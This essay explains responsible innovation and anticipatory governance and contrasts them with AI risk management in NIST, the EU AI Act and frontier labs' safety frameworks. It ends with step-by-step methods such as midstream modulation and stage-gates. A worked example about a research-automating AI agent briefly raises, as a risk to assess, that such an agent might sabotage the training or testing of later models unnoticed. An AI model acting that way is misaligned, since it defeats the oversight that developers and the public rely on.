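# Anticipatory governance and responsible innovation as alternatives to AI risk management

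## What are responsible innovation, anticipatory governance and risk management?

Responsible innovation and anticipatory governance are approaches to steering new technologies. Scholars and research funders in Europe and the United States developed them in the 2000s and early 2010s, largely with nanotechnology in mind. People who use either approach ask what a technology is for, who chose that purpose and what society could do instead, and they try to ask early enough for the answers to change the work. In risk management, the more familiar practice, people ask what harm a technology could do and how to limit it.

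Companies and governments have mostly approached the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) through risk management. This is especially true of frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Three of them, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have each published a frontier safety framework, a policy that sets out the safeguards the lab must have in place if a model has certain dangerous capabilities. Some critics, many of them from science and technology studies (the academic field that examines how science, technology and society shape one another), think this approach lets the labs decide what the technology is for. Whether they are right depends partly on what "responsible innovation", "anticipatory governance" and "risk management" mean, and people use all three terms loosely.

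### Risk management in four steps

Suppose a town council wants to put a climbing frame in a park. Its safety officer first lists what could go wrong, such as a child falling, a hand getting stuck or a bolt rusting through. The officer then estimates how likely each accident is and how badly it would hurt someone, which lets the council compare a common bruise with a rare broken neck. Next, the council reduces the risks it can, with a rubber surface, a lower top bar and a yearly inspection. Finally, somebody has to decide whether the remaining danger is acceptable, and the council puts up the frame if it is.

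This procedure doesn't require anyone to ask whether the neighbourhood wanted a climbing frame rather than a vegetable garden, or why the council chose the frame. The last step, deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable, comes close. People accept a danger only in return for some benefit, so a council that accepts the risk must have some view of what the frame is worth, and a council that finds the risk too high can scrap the project. Risk management therefore has room for a judgement about benefits, but no step for making that judgement carefully.

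René von Schomberg, a philosopher who worked at the European Commission, saw the same gap in how modern states treat technology as a whole. His *A vision of Responsible Research and Innovation* (2013) argues that states formally check a product's safety, quality and efficacy before a firm may sell it, but have no comparable procedure for checking its benefits. They take market success as proof of benefit. (Medicines are a partial exception, since some regulators also ask whether a drug is worth its price.) Governments justify public spending on research in similarly general terms. One estimate held that the European Union (EU) could gain 3.7 million jobs by 2025 if it met its research spending target, regardless of what researchers invented.

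Von Schomberg gives a respectable reason for this asymmetry. People want different things, and a varied market can satisfy them without anyone officially deciding what counts as an improvement. Anyone who wants public discussion of purposes has to explain why it would do better than the market.

### Collingridge's dilemma

They also have to explain when the discussion should happen. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the difficulty in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. A technology is easy to change early on, but nobody yet knows enough about its effects to justify changing it. By the time its effects are clear, firms, jobs and habits have formed around it, and "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

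A developer may know little at the start about how a technology will be used. Microsoft made the Kinect, a motion sensor, for playing video games, but surgeons began using it in keyhole operations, which von Schomberg notes Microsoft had not foreseen at all. Predicting effects is even harder for general-purpose technologies, such as today's leading AI models, because they have too many possible uses for anyone to infer their effects from a single intended application.

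Advocates of responsible innovation often present their approach as an answer to Collingridge's dilemma. Genus and Stirling complain that these advocates cite Collingridge a lot but engage little with his work. Much of his advice was about how to act well in ignorance rather than how to forecast better. He recommended preferring technologies whose mistakes people can correct (he called this corrigibility), keeping several options open so that nobody depends on one, and making experts less dogmatic. Some useful knowledge is still available early. For example, a planner may know how similar projects tend to go wrong without knowing how a particular one will.

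Collingridge also thought that many small units of production leave society more room for manoeuvre than a few very large ones that depend on specialised, capital-intensive infrastructure. Frontier AI does poorly by that measure, because a handful of companies build it in enormous data centres.

### Two definitions of responsible innovation

In 2013 Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten published the framework for responsible innovation that British funders later used. They defined responsible innovation as the "collective stewardship" of today's research and new technology, for the sake of the future. The word "collective" is important because it means responsibility is shared, rather than falling on the inventor alone or on the regulator who arrives afterwards. They divided the idea into four dimensions: anticipation, reflexivity, inclusion and responsiveness. Roughly, an institution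 should imagine several futures, examine its own assumptions in public, bring in outsiders, and be able to change course in response to what it learns.

This definition leaves the destination open. Stewardship towards what? The people who take part have to work that out between them.

In 2011, von Schomberg first circulated a definition of responsible research and innovation (RRI, the label the EU prefers). He described it as a process in which innovators and other members of society become "mutually responsive to each other", with the aim of making innovation and its products ethically acceptable, sustainable and socially desirable. The definition doesn't specify what counts as desirable, and von Schomberg did not think philosophy could settle that. Others had urged scientists to join a general search for the common good, but he doubted that people with rival ideas of a good life would ever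 agree on what it was. He looked instead for goals that Europeans had already agreed on democratically.

Von Schomberg found his goals for research in Article 3 of the Treaty on European Union, which commits the EU to sustainable development, full employment, social justice, equality between women and men, environmental protection, scientific and technological advance, and a highly competitive market economy. He calls such goals "normative anchor points". A research funder can use them to say that some effects of research are the right ones, without first needing agreement on what a good life is.

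The list has obvious appeal because elected governments signed it. But its goals conflict, as competitiveness and environmental protection often do, and the list gives a funder no basis for choosing between them. The goals are also so broad that almost any project can claim to serve one. Genus and Stirling describe something close to this in EU research policy, where officials typically start from a technology already under way and look for a social problem it might solve, and much less often start from the problem and ask which technology would suit it. A European treaty also gives no mandate to anyone in the United States, where the best-known frontier labs do most of their business.

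The British and European versions developed in parallel, according to Owen, von Schomberg and Macnaghten in *An unfinished journey?* (2021). They are similar enough that "responsible innovation" can refer to both, but they differ on where the goals of innovation should come from. Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten leave the goals to be settled through the process, while von Schomberg takes them from the treaty.

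### Anticipatory governance

Anticipatory governance is the American counterpart of responsible innovation. The standard early statement is a handbook chapter by Barben, Fisher and colleagues (2008), *Anticipatory Governance of Nanotechnology*, whose subtitle lists three activities: foresight, engagement and integration. David Guston, a political scientist at Arizona State University, co-wrote the chapter. His *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* (2014) has the definition that most people now quote: "a broad-based capacity extended through society" for managing emerging technologies "while such management is still possible". The last phrase responds to Collingridge's argument that technologies are hard to control once they are established.

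In an earlier article, *The Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies* (2010), Guston complained that debates about new technology tend to offer only "doing" and "banning". He illustrates the first attitude with a slogan from the 1933 Chicago World's Fair: "Science finds, genius invents, industry applies, man adapts." The options between the two include licences, liability rules, patents, treaties, technical standards, codes of conduct, public protest and the everyday choices of scientists in the laboratory. Guston's "capacity" for anticipatory governance is a society's ability to use any of these in time, rather than a new agency or law.

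Anticipation, or foresight, means working out several plausible futures for people to discuss, without trying to predict which one will happen. Guston traces the word "anticipation" to the Latin for taking something in beforehand, and connects it with "capability". Engagement is a two-way exchange between researchers and the public. Integration means that social scientists work alongside natural scientists and engineers, often in the laboratory.

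Barben and colleagues argued that these activities have to run together. Guston's reasons are that citizens need scenarios to deliberate about, scenario writers need scientists to catch their technical errors, and scientists can take account of public values only if someone has collected them. Guston admitted that running the activities together depends on large, long-lasting grants.

Other scholars raised more basic doubts, and Guston answered three of them in the 2014 article. They argued that nanotechnology was so indistinct that it was hard to say what was being governed, that the public knew almost nothing about it, and that social scientists who worked so closely with researchers might become complicit in their overconfidence. Guston replied that anticipatory governance may not solve the problem of governing technology, but it gives people left out of earlier debates a chance to propose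 their own futures. The concern about complicity is just as serious now that the researchers may work for an AI company.

### Where the ideas came from

The hope behind all this is old. In 1945 Detlev Bronk, later president of the US National Academy of Sciences, told Congress that social scientists should work "hand-in-hand with natural scientists", so that many problems might never arise. In the 1960s American analysts began to practise technology assessment, which studies a technology's likely consequences to inform policymakers, and Congress later set up its own office to do this. In *Future Shock*, at the start of the 1970s, the writer Alvin Toffler called for an "anticipatory democracy" in which ordinary people would help to govern technological change. Guston thinks that what he means by "anticipatory" is not radically different from what Toffler meant.

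The Human Genome Project, the international effort to read all of human DNA, introduced another model at the end of the 1980s, when its funders also paid for research into the ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI) of the work. Scholars could study the consequences of a science while it was still under way, but they mostly assessed work whose direction others had chosen. Owen and colleagues report that European officials eventually judged the approach inadequate for fields such as AI, robotics and brain simulation.

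US nanotechnology policy went further. In a 2003 act, Congress told the government's nanotechnology programme to study the social side of the field, integrate social concerns into laboratory research and seek regular public input. The National Science Foundation, which funds much of American academic science, then invited bids for a centre on nanotechnology in society. According to Guston, the foundation first planned one centre at about $13 million, then split the money between Arizona State ($6.2 million) and the University of California, Santa Barbara ($5 million) for 2005 to 2010. Arizona State had to drop two of its four planned research themes, including environmental health and safety, the theme closest to ordinary risk management.

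In Britain the push came from public anger over "mad cow disease" and then over genetically modified crops. In 2000 a House of Lords committee acknowledged that citizens distrusted official science. Policy until then had relied on the deficit model, which holds that people object to a technology because they don't understand it, and that explaining it better will change their minds. Reformers, including James Wilsdon and Rebecca Willis in 2004, called instead for "upstream" engagement, in which the public discusses a technology before companies and funders have committed themselves to it. Nanotechnology gave officials a chance to avoid repeating the dispute over modified crops. Critics have since objected that the decisive commitments are often made even earlier, in places that public meetings don't reach, a point Genus and Stirling take up.

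### Who adopted them, and what became of the support

In May 2011 the European Commission invited academics and science-policy officials to Brussels for a workshop on responsible research and innovation (RRI). Few of them had heard of it. The official who opened the meeting told them, "We need your help to define what is responsible research and innovation." The Commission was using the term before it had been defined, which partly explains what happened next. Owen and colleagues, who describe themselves as early champions of RRI, recount this story and are open about their disappointment.

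The Commission had mixed motives. Some officials thought public involvement was right for democratic reasons, or would improve the science. Others wanted Europeans to trust and accept new technologies because they thought Europe's competitiveness depended on it. By 2013 the Commission had four options, ranging from business as usual to a legally binding initiative, and it chose "improved business as usual". In practice RRI became a set of six "keys": public engagement, gender equality, ethics, science education, open access and governance. Most of these were already headings in the Commission's work programme, which made them easy to administer and measure. Officials later dropped governance because they found it too hard to implement.

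Horizon 2020, the EU's research programme for 2014 to 2020, set aside €462 million for its science-and-society strand, which had funded about 150 responsible research and innovation (RRI) projects by 2020. But support inside the Commission was already declining. Von Schomberg left the department responsible in 2012 and others soon followed. A new research commissioner, Carlos Moedas, arrived in 2015 with a different priority, open science.

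Elsewhere the idea spread through research funders. The Dutch research council started a responsible innovation programme in 2008. In Britain, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a public body that funds university research, adopted the framework of Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten as policy in 2014. Norway's research council followed with its own programme, and China included responsible innovation in its five-year science plan starting in 2016. Formal adoption did not always lead to thorough use, and Owen and colleagues describe the uptake as patchy even in Britain. In the United States, Guston warned in 2010 that the National Science Foundation planned to end the programme that funded both nanotechnology centres.

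Horizon Europe, the EU research programme for 2021 to 2027, still names responsible research and innovation (RRI) in its legal text. As of 2026, however, RRI has no dedicated programme there and survives mostly as separate provisions. Grant applicants have to describe their open-science practices, many institutions need a gender equality plan to qualify, and applicants to some calls are asked to involve citizens in setting the research agenda. The term "anticipatory" has fared better. In 2023 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that advises governments on policy, proposed a general anticipatory framework for governing emerging technologies at the national or international level.

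## What do these frameworks ask about AI that risk management leaves out?

A risk assessor can finish the job without asking why a project exists. Members of the public often do ask. Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten (2013), in *Developing a framework for responsible innovation*, drew on 17 public dialogues about science and technology in the UK, and collected the kinds of question that people put to scientists or wished scientists would put to themselves. They sorted them into questions about the product (what a technology will do), the process (how people develop and govern it, and which people) and the purpose (why anyone is developing it at all). In slightly simpler wording, the questions are:

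| Product | Process | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Who will bear the risks, and who will get the benefits? | How should people draw up standards and apply them? | Why are researchers doing this? |
| What other effects can we anticipate? | How should we define and measure risks and benefits? | Are their motives open, and in the public interest? |
| How might these effects change? | Who is in control? | Who will benefit? |
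| What don't we know? | Who is taking part? | What will they gain? |
| What might we never know? | Who will answer for any failures? | What could people do instead? |
| | How can we tell whether we are right? | |

The dialogues took place in Britain years before ChatGPT, so they are weak evidence of what people most want to know about AI, but the same questions apply easily to it.

Risk assessors already address many of the questions in the product column and some in the process column, since somebody has to set standards and answer for failures. The main AI risk management documents also discuss purposes, so critics who think risk management falls short in this area would be wrong to say that it ignores purposes altogether.

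The criticism is stronger if we distinguish recording a purpose from opening it to challenge. A town council records a purpose when an official writes "children's play" on the form for a new climbing frame. It opens that purpose to challenge when neighbours who would prefer a vegetable garden can argue for one before the council buys anything, and could change its decision.

### Purposes in the NIST framework

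The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), from the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has four parts, called govern, map, measure and manage. Under "map", before measuring any risk, an organisation records its AI system's purpose, how it might be useful and where people will use it, along with the business case and its own goals for AI. It also examines the likely benefits and costs. It should then know enough to make a first "go/no-go" decision on whether to build or use the system. Later, under "manage", it decides whether the system achieves its purpose and whether to proceed.

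A hospital might want an AI system to decide which patients a doctor sees first. If its managers follow NIST's advice, they write down that the aim is shorter waits for the sickest patients, estimate how much the system would help, and cancel it if the case for it is weak. They also consider alternatives that don't involve AI, such as hiring another nurse. These steps cover much of the purpose column.

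But NIST mentions the alternatives as one way to reduce the risks of an AI system, so the managers compare the nurse and the software mainly on safety. They needn't ask whether long waits were the hospital's most pressing problem. NIST encourages organisations to gather outside views, but the managers decide what to do with them. The framework is also voluntary, so a hospital can skip the go/no-go decision without breaking any rule. NIST describes its guidance as "use-case agnostic", which means it suits any use of AI and NIST takes no position on which uses are worth having.

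### Purposes in the EU AI Act

Purpose has legal consequences under the EU AI Act, which became law in 2024. The Act divides AI systems into tiers by risk, and a system's tier depends largely on its "intended purpose", meaning the use its provider (roughly, the company that develops and sells it) has in mind. The provider of software that ranks films for a streaming service has few duties, but software that ranks job applicants counts as high-risk, so its provider has to manage risks, keep technical records and make human oversight possible.

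European legislators went further with a short list of uses and banned them. Article 5 of the AI Act prohibits social scoring, for example, and most attempts to infer people's emotions at work or at school. A company can't get round these bans by adding safeguards or showing that its customers are satisfied. This is the clearest case in AI governance of people outside the industry deciding that a purpose is unacceptable and having the power to stop a project. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University describes such bans as more precautionary than the usual tools of risk management. A fair account of how governments handle AI risk still has to include them because they are part of the Act, though a critic might say that they don't count as risk management.

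Outside that list, the provider states the purpose and nobody has to ask whether it is a good one. A company selling software to rank job applicants must show that it has dealt with the risks, but not that employers choose better people or that applicants get a fairer hearing. The Knight essay adds that providers mostly assess their own systems, the main exception being AI used as a safety component in a product that already needs external checks.

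Intended purpose is also hard to apply to frontier labs' models, which write code, tutor children and summarise contracts. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk", which regulators identify mainly by their capabilities and the amount of computing used to train them. The Act's purpose-based rules therefore apply least directly to the companies training the most powerful models.

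### Purposes in the labs' own frameworks

Frontier safety frameworks also start from capability, since dangerous capabilities trigger the safeguards. The UK government described this approach in *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), published before its AI safety summit, but it also recognised an earlier choice. The first item in the document's list of decisions that deserve care as AI grows more capable is "what models to develop and how". The document also advises labs to consider a model's potential benefits. But most of the advice that follows is about risk thresholds, safeguards and preparing to pause, and very little is about how a lab should choose what to develop.

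Anthropic has the most explicit treatment of benefits. Under the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months and has to explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. In the first report, published in February 2026, Anthropic argued that being a leading AI company lets it steer AI towards good uses, make safety practices cheap enough for competitors to copy, and tell the public and policymakers what is coming. Its examples included discounts of 70–75% for nonprofits and research tools that more than 10,000 scientists had used in the previous 28 days. It concluded that its work to date had passed "a societal cost-benefit test", but acknowledged that it wasn't obvious whether speeding up AI in general was good or bad for the world.

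This is a fairly candid public answer to a question about purpose, but Anthropic limited it to the difference the company itself makes, beyond the effects of the industry as a whole. That is a reason to have Anthropic among the frontier labs if such labs are going to exist, but the answer offers much less explanation of why anyone should build these models.

The company also assesses its own work. Its staff write the report, and the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" make the final decision. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects some of the directors, must also approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models would pose similar risks anyway. When Anthropic reached the same favourable conclusion in August, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, replied, "They would think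 that." He granted that several of the claimed benefits had some merit, but thought the company couldn't be objective about them. One claimed benefit was that Anthropic had held to its "red lines" on surveillance and autonomous weapons, which means a company decided what AI should not be for.

Outside reviewers could in theory provide the challenge. Under Anthropic's policy, they judge whether a Risk Report has enough information, whether its reasoning is sound and how to reduce the risks further. They can dispute any of its main claims, presumably including the one about benefits. However, the policy requires them to be experts in testing for dangerous capabilities, which gives them no special knowledge of whether society needs the model.

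Anthropic says it is free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is right, so it could stop a project because the benefits looked poor. Its firm promises to delay would not require it to stop work on a safe model with no benefit, because they concern catastrophic risk. They apply when Anthropic has a clear lead in highly capable models, or when all its close competitors have strong safety measures and it has fallen behind them.

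OpenAI mostly takes the benefit for granted. Its *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) says that AI able to improve itself could unlock "helpful capabilities faster" and could also make human control harder. The rest of the framework is about the second possibility. OpenAI promises not to deploy very capable models until it has safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm, so a risk finding can hold back a release. The company started rewriting the framework in August 2026 (Constantin, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026). A month later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).

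That would be a real change because it puts a checkpoint inside development, when, as Collingridge argued, a technology is still fairly easy to alter. But the documents OpenAI has in mind are arguments about risk, and a lab could write a perfect one without saying why it wants the model.

Google DeepMind (2025) says its assessments end in "explicit determinations of risk acceptability". Judging whether a risk is acceptable requires a view of the benefits, and here the company forms that view.

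So purposes do appear in AI risk management, sometimes prominently. What is missing, apart from the European bans, is a point at which somebody other than the developer can say that a purpose isn't good enough and have the project change as a result. (Several labs have consulted the public in other ways, mostly about how their models should behave.)

It matters who answers these questions. The Knight essay cites the political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, who argued in 2009 that firms make poor regulators of themselves because they lack independence, are relatively weak on questions of values, and represent few people beyond those with an economic stake. Abbott and Snidal were writing about labour, human rights and environmental standards, but their argument seems to apply to AI companies too. Other scholars reply that regulators realistically have to rely on developers, who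 have most of the money and expertise. That is a good reason to have developers run the tests, but a much weaker one to let them decide a model's purpose, since they can know how to train it without knowing whether the public wants it.

### A worked example: an agent that automates AI research

Suppose a lab plans to build an AI agent that can do the jobs of the lab's researchers. The agent would read results, propose experiments, write the code and help train the next model, while people mostly watched.

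Labs are already some way towards this. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic was heavily using an unreleased model internally to write code, generate data and act as an agent. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* adds that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, writes a large majority of the code that goes into the company's products. Anthropic said its research was significantly faster as a result, though not yet twice as fast.

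A risk assessor would ask something like this:

- How much of the researchers' work can the agent do, and how much does it speed up progress?
- Could it sabotage the training or testing of later models without anyone noticing?
- Could a thief or a malicious employee use it to cause a catastrophe?
- Are the monitoring and security good enough, and who has checked?

Anthropic has a detailed test for the first of these. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also crosses if AI progress doubles in speed, the automation of research is plausibly a large part of the reason, and the trend looks likely to accelerate further. Doubling means making two years' progress in one, so if a normal year brings a ninefold gain in effective scale (more computing combined with better algorithms), a doubled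 year brings a gain of about 81-fold (nine times nine). In July 2026 the company clarified a case that had caused trouble. A model does not cross the threshold if AI tools make progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be but other factors keep the overall pace level.

Even a definition this careful is hard to apply. In February, Anthropic decided that its models were not close to automating research. Most of its tests of autonomy had become too easy to be informative, so the finding rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff members, according to the *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

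OpenAI's most serious threshold for self-improvement includes progress at five times the earlier speed, sustained for several months. The post *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that about three years' worth of progress could accumulate before the company had to act. It also notes that OpenAI hasn't defined the improvement it would be measuring, and that no outside evaluator tested GPT-5.5 in this category. It proposes halting once a model can succeed half the time at tasks that take a person two months, as judged by an independent body.

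These are worthwhile arguments about where to draw the line and who should measure it. Suppose the critics won all of them. The lab would have a clear threshold, a good test and an independent judge, and still nobody would have asked why it wants to automate AI research. Someone working from the responsible innovation questions would add:

- Why speed up AI research in particular, when the same computing power could go to medicine or to making existing models safer?
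- Who gains if it works, and what do they gain? Who loses work, influence or time to adapt?
- Who decided that faster progress was desirable, and could anyone outside the lab have persuaded them otherwise?
- Would a more limited tool do, such as one that checks researchers' work but can't run a project alone?
- What would the lab have to hear to change the plan?

In its February report, Anthropic said that faster AI development could leave the world less time to understand AI, adapt to it and regulate it. It said that faster development could also preserve democracies' lead over authoritarian states, and make it more likely that people build very advanced AI with methods like today's, which Anthropic considers less prone to producing dangerous goals. The company treated all this as a caveat to its finding that the risks were low. In a responsible innovation process, the pace of development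 would be a main subject of discussion, and the discussion would include people from outside the company, some of whom might well agree with Anthropic.

The research agent also doesn't have to pass the market test, which von Schomberg saw as the usual substitute for such a discussion. A chatbot has to attract users, but if a lab keeps its research agent for internal use, the public can't decline to buy it, although the agent may affect them more than any product on sale.

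### In defence of risk management

Defenders of risk management can reply that its questions are narrow so that they can be tested. One of Anthropic's thresholds is whether a model could significantly help people with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a biological or chemical weapon capable of catastrophic damage. Researchers can design an experiment to test this. In 2023 the UK government advised defining thresholds so specifically that several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed one. Nobody knows how to write such a specific test for whether something is "in the public interest".

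Frontier AI doesn't always live up to this ideal. The same British document says that testable observations probably wouldn't detect every risk reliably, and the survey of 16 staff shows what can happen when tests are no longer enough. Companies can also change their own thresholds. In May 2026 Anthropic revised its trigger for novel weapons, from AI that can "significantly help" dangerous groups to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. It said the new wording was closer to the threat it had in mind. It later reported that its models might give such groups a significant boost but did not meet the new threshold. Still, outsiders could see the change and argue about it, which is harder with a vague promise to benefit humanity.

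Risk management is also easier to enforce. A regulator can check whether a company ran the tests it promised to run. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, describes the labs' voluntary frameworks as a foundation for laws in California and New York and for the EU AI Act. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a document explaining how its safety practices fit California's law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. A regulator who had to enforce good purposes would need to judge motives, and a government with that power might use it against companies it disliked.

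However, many of the labs' promises are still voluntary, so a company can withdraw them. According to GovAI, Anthropic originally committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In February 2026, the company replaced this with conditional commitments, arguing that if a careful lab stopped alone, careless ones might be left to develop AI without it.

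The best argument for risk management is that people who disagree about almost everything else can agree on it. Someone who expects AI to cure cancer and someone who wishes nobody had invented it can both want to stop it from helping a terrorist start a pandemic. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* took 18 months of work with more than 240 organisations from business, universities, civil society and government. Those organisations would probably not have agreed on what AI is for.

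That agreement is fairly strong for catastrophes and much weaker for other harms. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework, and NIST is now revising it. The organisations had agreed on what to worry about, but a new government disagreed with part of their list. People who differ about ends will often differ about which harms count, so risk management doesn't avoid the argument over purposes as completely as its defenders hope.

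However, it can involve more people without taking up that argument. Although the Knight essay criticizes current practice, it recommends involving outside experts in strategic decisions about where and how to reduce harm. A lab that followed this advice would have better answers to the process questions, such as who is taking part and how anyone knows that they are right, but its reasons for building the research agent could stay the same.

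## How do they work, step by step?

Questions about purpose change nothing unless somebody has the job of asking them and somebody else has to act on the answers. Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten listed techniques an organisation could use for each of their four dimensions (anticipation, reflexivity, inclusion and responsiveness), along with obstacles it would probably meet. Most of the techniques already existed.

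In the late 2000s, for example, a laboratory was designing a table-top device to scan a little blood, urine or saliva for signs of disease before the patient felt ill. Guston's centre at Arizona State University held a scenario workshop with the researchers, which led them to change the focus of their work. The workshop dealt mainly with anticipation. Suppose the same laboratory had gone through all four dimensions.

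### Anticipation

The researchers would start by imagining several plausible futures. What if the scanner found diseases that nobody could treat? What if employers demanded to see the results? What if it worked well, but sent many healthy people to the doctor over one odd reading? A foresight specialist or social scientist often runs these sessions, and may invite doctors, patients and funders as well as the research team.

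Organisations prepare the material in several ways. Some practise horizon scanning, a regular search for early signs of change. Others write scenarios, which describe possible worlds in enough detail for people to argue about them. In vision assessment, analysts study the promises that scientists and companies are already making about a technology and identify the assumptions behind them.

Staff at Arizona State wrote scenes about nanotechnology and human enhancement, drawing on the scientific literature. Researchers in the field removed the technical errors, and teachers then used the scenes in class. Guston explained that the scenes were worth writing because people otherwise had nothing concrete to discuss. Most investors and governments backed nanotechnology because they expected a revolution, but the products then on sale gave little hint of one.

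Scenario work costs money, and many scientists are reluctant to speculate or see the exercise as a threat to their autonomy. Deciding which futures are plausible enough to include is also hard. Guston's team noticed that scenario writers relied on plausibility without having worked out what it meant, and started a separate project on it with researchers at Oxford.

### Reflexivity and midstream modulation

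Scientists already question their results, but reflexivity means also questioning their assumptions about the work itself. For example, people who build an early-diagnosis scanner probably assume that earlier diagnosis is better. It often is, but someone with an untreatable disease might prefer not to know for a few more years. A laboratory full of engineers could work for a long time without anyone raising that possibility.

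Scientists can be very careful without being reflexive. In 1975, molecular biologists met at Asilomar in California to agree on rules for early genetic engineering. They devised physical and biological ways to stop modified organisms from escaping, and some scientists still cite the meeting as proof that researchers can govern themselves. But the participants treated genetic engineering as a health and safety issue. In *Responsible research and innovation*, Stilgoe and Guston relay the criticism that the meeting neglected economic and political questions, which left scientists and policymakers unprepared for later disputes about industrial biotechnology.

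An institution can encourage reflexivity with codes of conduct, training alongside people from other disciplines, or a moratorium that gives everyone time to think. The usual obstacle is that scientists regard social and ethical questions as somebody else's job, so the institution has to change their job descriptions as well as their attitudes.

It can also put a social scientist in the laboratory. Fisher, Mahajan and Mitcham proposed a method for this, called midstream modulation, in 2006. They pictured research as a river. Upstream, funders decide what to support, and downstream, regulators and customers decide what to do with the results. Midstream, scientists make hundreds of small choices about materials, methods and targets, which the social scientist tries to influence, or "modulate".

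The visitor typically stays for about twelve weeks, learns the science, attends group meetings and talks regularly with researchers about whatever they are deciding at the time. Each conversation covers four things:

- the problem or opportunity that calls for a decision
- what the researcher is taking into account
- what else the researcher could do
- what might follow from each choice, including for people outside the laboratory

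Say a chemist wants the scanner to look for a certain protein because it is easy to detect. The visitor asks what the alternatives are, and the chemist mentions a protein that is harder to detect but would reveal a disease that doctors can treat. The chemist may or may not switch. The visitor can't make the decision and doesn't arrive with the right answers. Over the weeks, researchers are supposed to notice the social considerations that already affect their choices, and perhaps use them deliberately.

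Guston's centre trained ten doctoral students for a set of 20 such studies in North America, Western Europe and East Asia, and reported that some scientists changed how they worked. The method is limited because by midstream the funder has already paid for a scanner, so the conversation is about which scanner to build, and hardly ever about whether the money should have gone to treatment instead.

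### Inclusion

Besides being invited, outsiders need room to question how the experts have framed the issue. Patients could be asked, for example, whether early diagnosis is what they most need from medical research, since they could answer that it isn't. Asking them whether the scanner's screen is easy to read would also be useful, but it would leave them little room to challenge the project's purpose.

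Organisers can choose from focus groups, citizens' juries, lay members on expert committees and many other formats. One of the most demanding is the consensus conference, which Danish officials made well known. A small group of ordinary citizens studies an issue, questions experts and writes a joint report. In spring 2008 Guston's centre adapted the format for the National Citizens' Technology Forum, which covered nanotechnology and human enhancement at six locations across the United States. Guston concluded that a fairly representative group of citizens could make discerning judgements about an emerging technology. Other researchers had doubts about the forum's online part and how much it demanded of participants.

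The forum had no direct connection to policymakers. Guston admitted this, and asked who would ever run one to influence policy directly. The same obstacle keeps recurring because an institution can hold an excellent public dialogue without deciding what the dialogue is for.

Stilgoe and Guston distinguish three reasons for involving the public: it may be right in itself, lead to better decisions, or build trust and make decisions easier to carry out. They note that many scholars think institutions mostly act for the last reason. On this view, the deficit model has survived, except that officials now think the public lacks trust rather than knowledge. Organisers also tend to push for consensus, which can hide disagreement decision-makers ought to hear about. And social scientists, who like designing dialogues, may focus on the design when the problem is the institution that commissioned the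 dialogue.

### Responsiveness and the stage-gate

Only people with authority, such as funders, managers and regulators, can redirect, slow or stop a project in response to findings from the other three dimensions. A funder can reorganise a research programme around a social problem, and a regulator can set standards or declare a moratorium. Designers can build values into a product from the start, for instance by making the scanner store its results only on the patient's phone. Obstacles include technology roadmaps that everyone has already agreed to, patents, institutional habits and leaders who don't want to hear bad news.

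The stage-gate is the most concrete of these techniques. It comes from business, where the management scholar Robert Cooper popularised it as a way to develop new products. A company divides a project into stages, with a gate between each one and the next. Before each gate, the project team gathers evidence on criteria that the company set in advance. A panel then judges the evidence against the criteria and decides whether the project goes ahead, stops, waits or returns to the previous stage for more work. In an ordinary company, the criteria are mostly about whether the product is feasible and will sell.

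People who use stage-gates for responsible innovation keep this procedure but change the criteria and the panel, as British research funders did for a geoengineering experiment. Before the scanner moved from prototype to patient trials, for example, the panel might ask whether the team had managed the safety risks, described how others might use the device, found out what patients thought of it, and planned to review these questions later. The panel would include people with no stake in the project, and the next instalment of funding would depend on its decision.

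Frontier safety frameworks already work rather like stage-gates, with capability thresholds as the gates and the required safeguards as the criteria. A lab could add a criterion about purpose and put outsiders on the review panel without creating a new process.

Stage-gates need a clear step from one stage to the next, which is easy to find in a patient trial and harder to find when a lab gradually hands more of its research to an AI agent. The panel also reviews only the project submitted to it, so it can reject the scanner but can't choose the treatment programme that nobody proposed.

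### Why use all four together?

Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten insist that the four dimensions must work together. If the scanner team imagined the future without outsiders, it would imagine only what engineers worry about. If it held a citizens' jury but had no way to change the project, the jurors would have wasted their time and might reasonably trust the laboratory less than before. A very responsive laboratory with no reflexivity might react to public unease by improving its publicity without questioning its own assumptions.

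"Developing a framework for responsible innovation" also acknowledges that the dimensions can conflict. Thinking about the future may draw more people into the discussion, and scientists may resist newcomers who question commitments the scientists made long ago. Inclusion also takes time, which slows the response. It can conflict with the stage-gate too, because participants should be free to say that the organisers are asking the wrong question, but a panel needs fixed criteria so that the project team knows what it has to show. A funder could let the public help write the criteria before the first gate, though later participants would then inherit someone else's framing.

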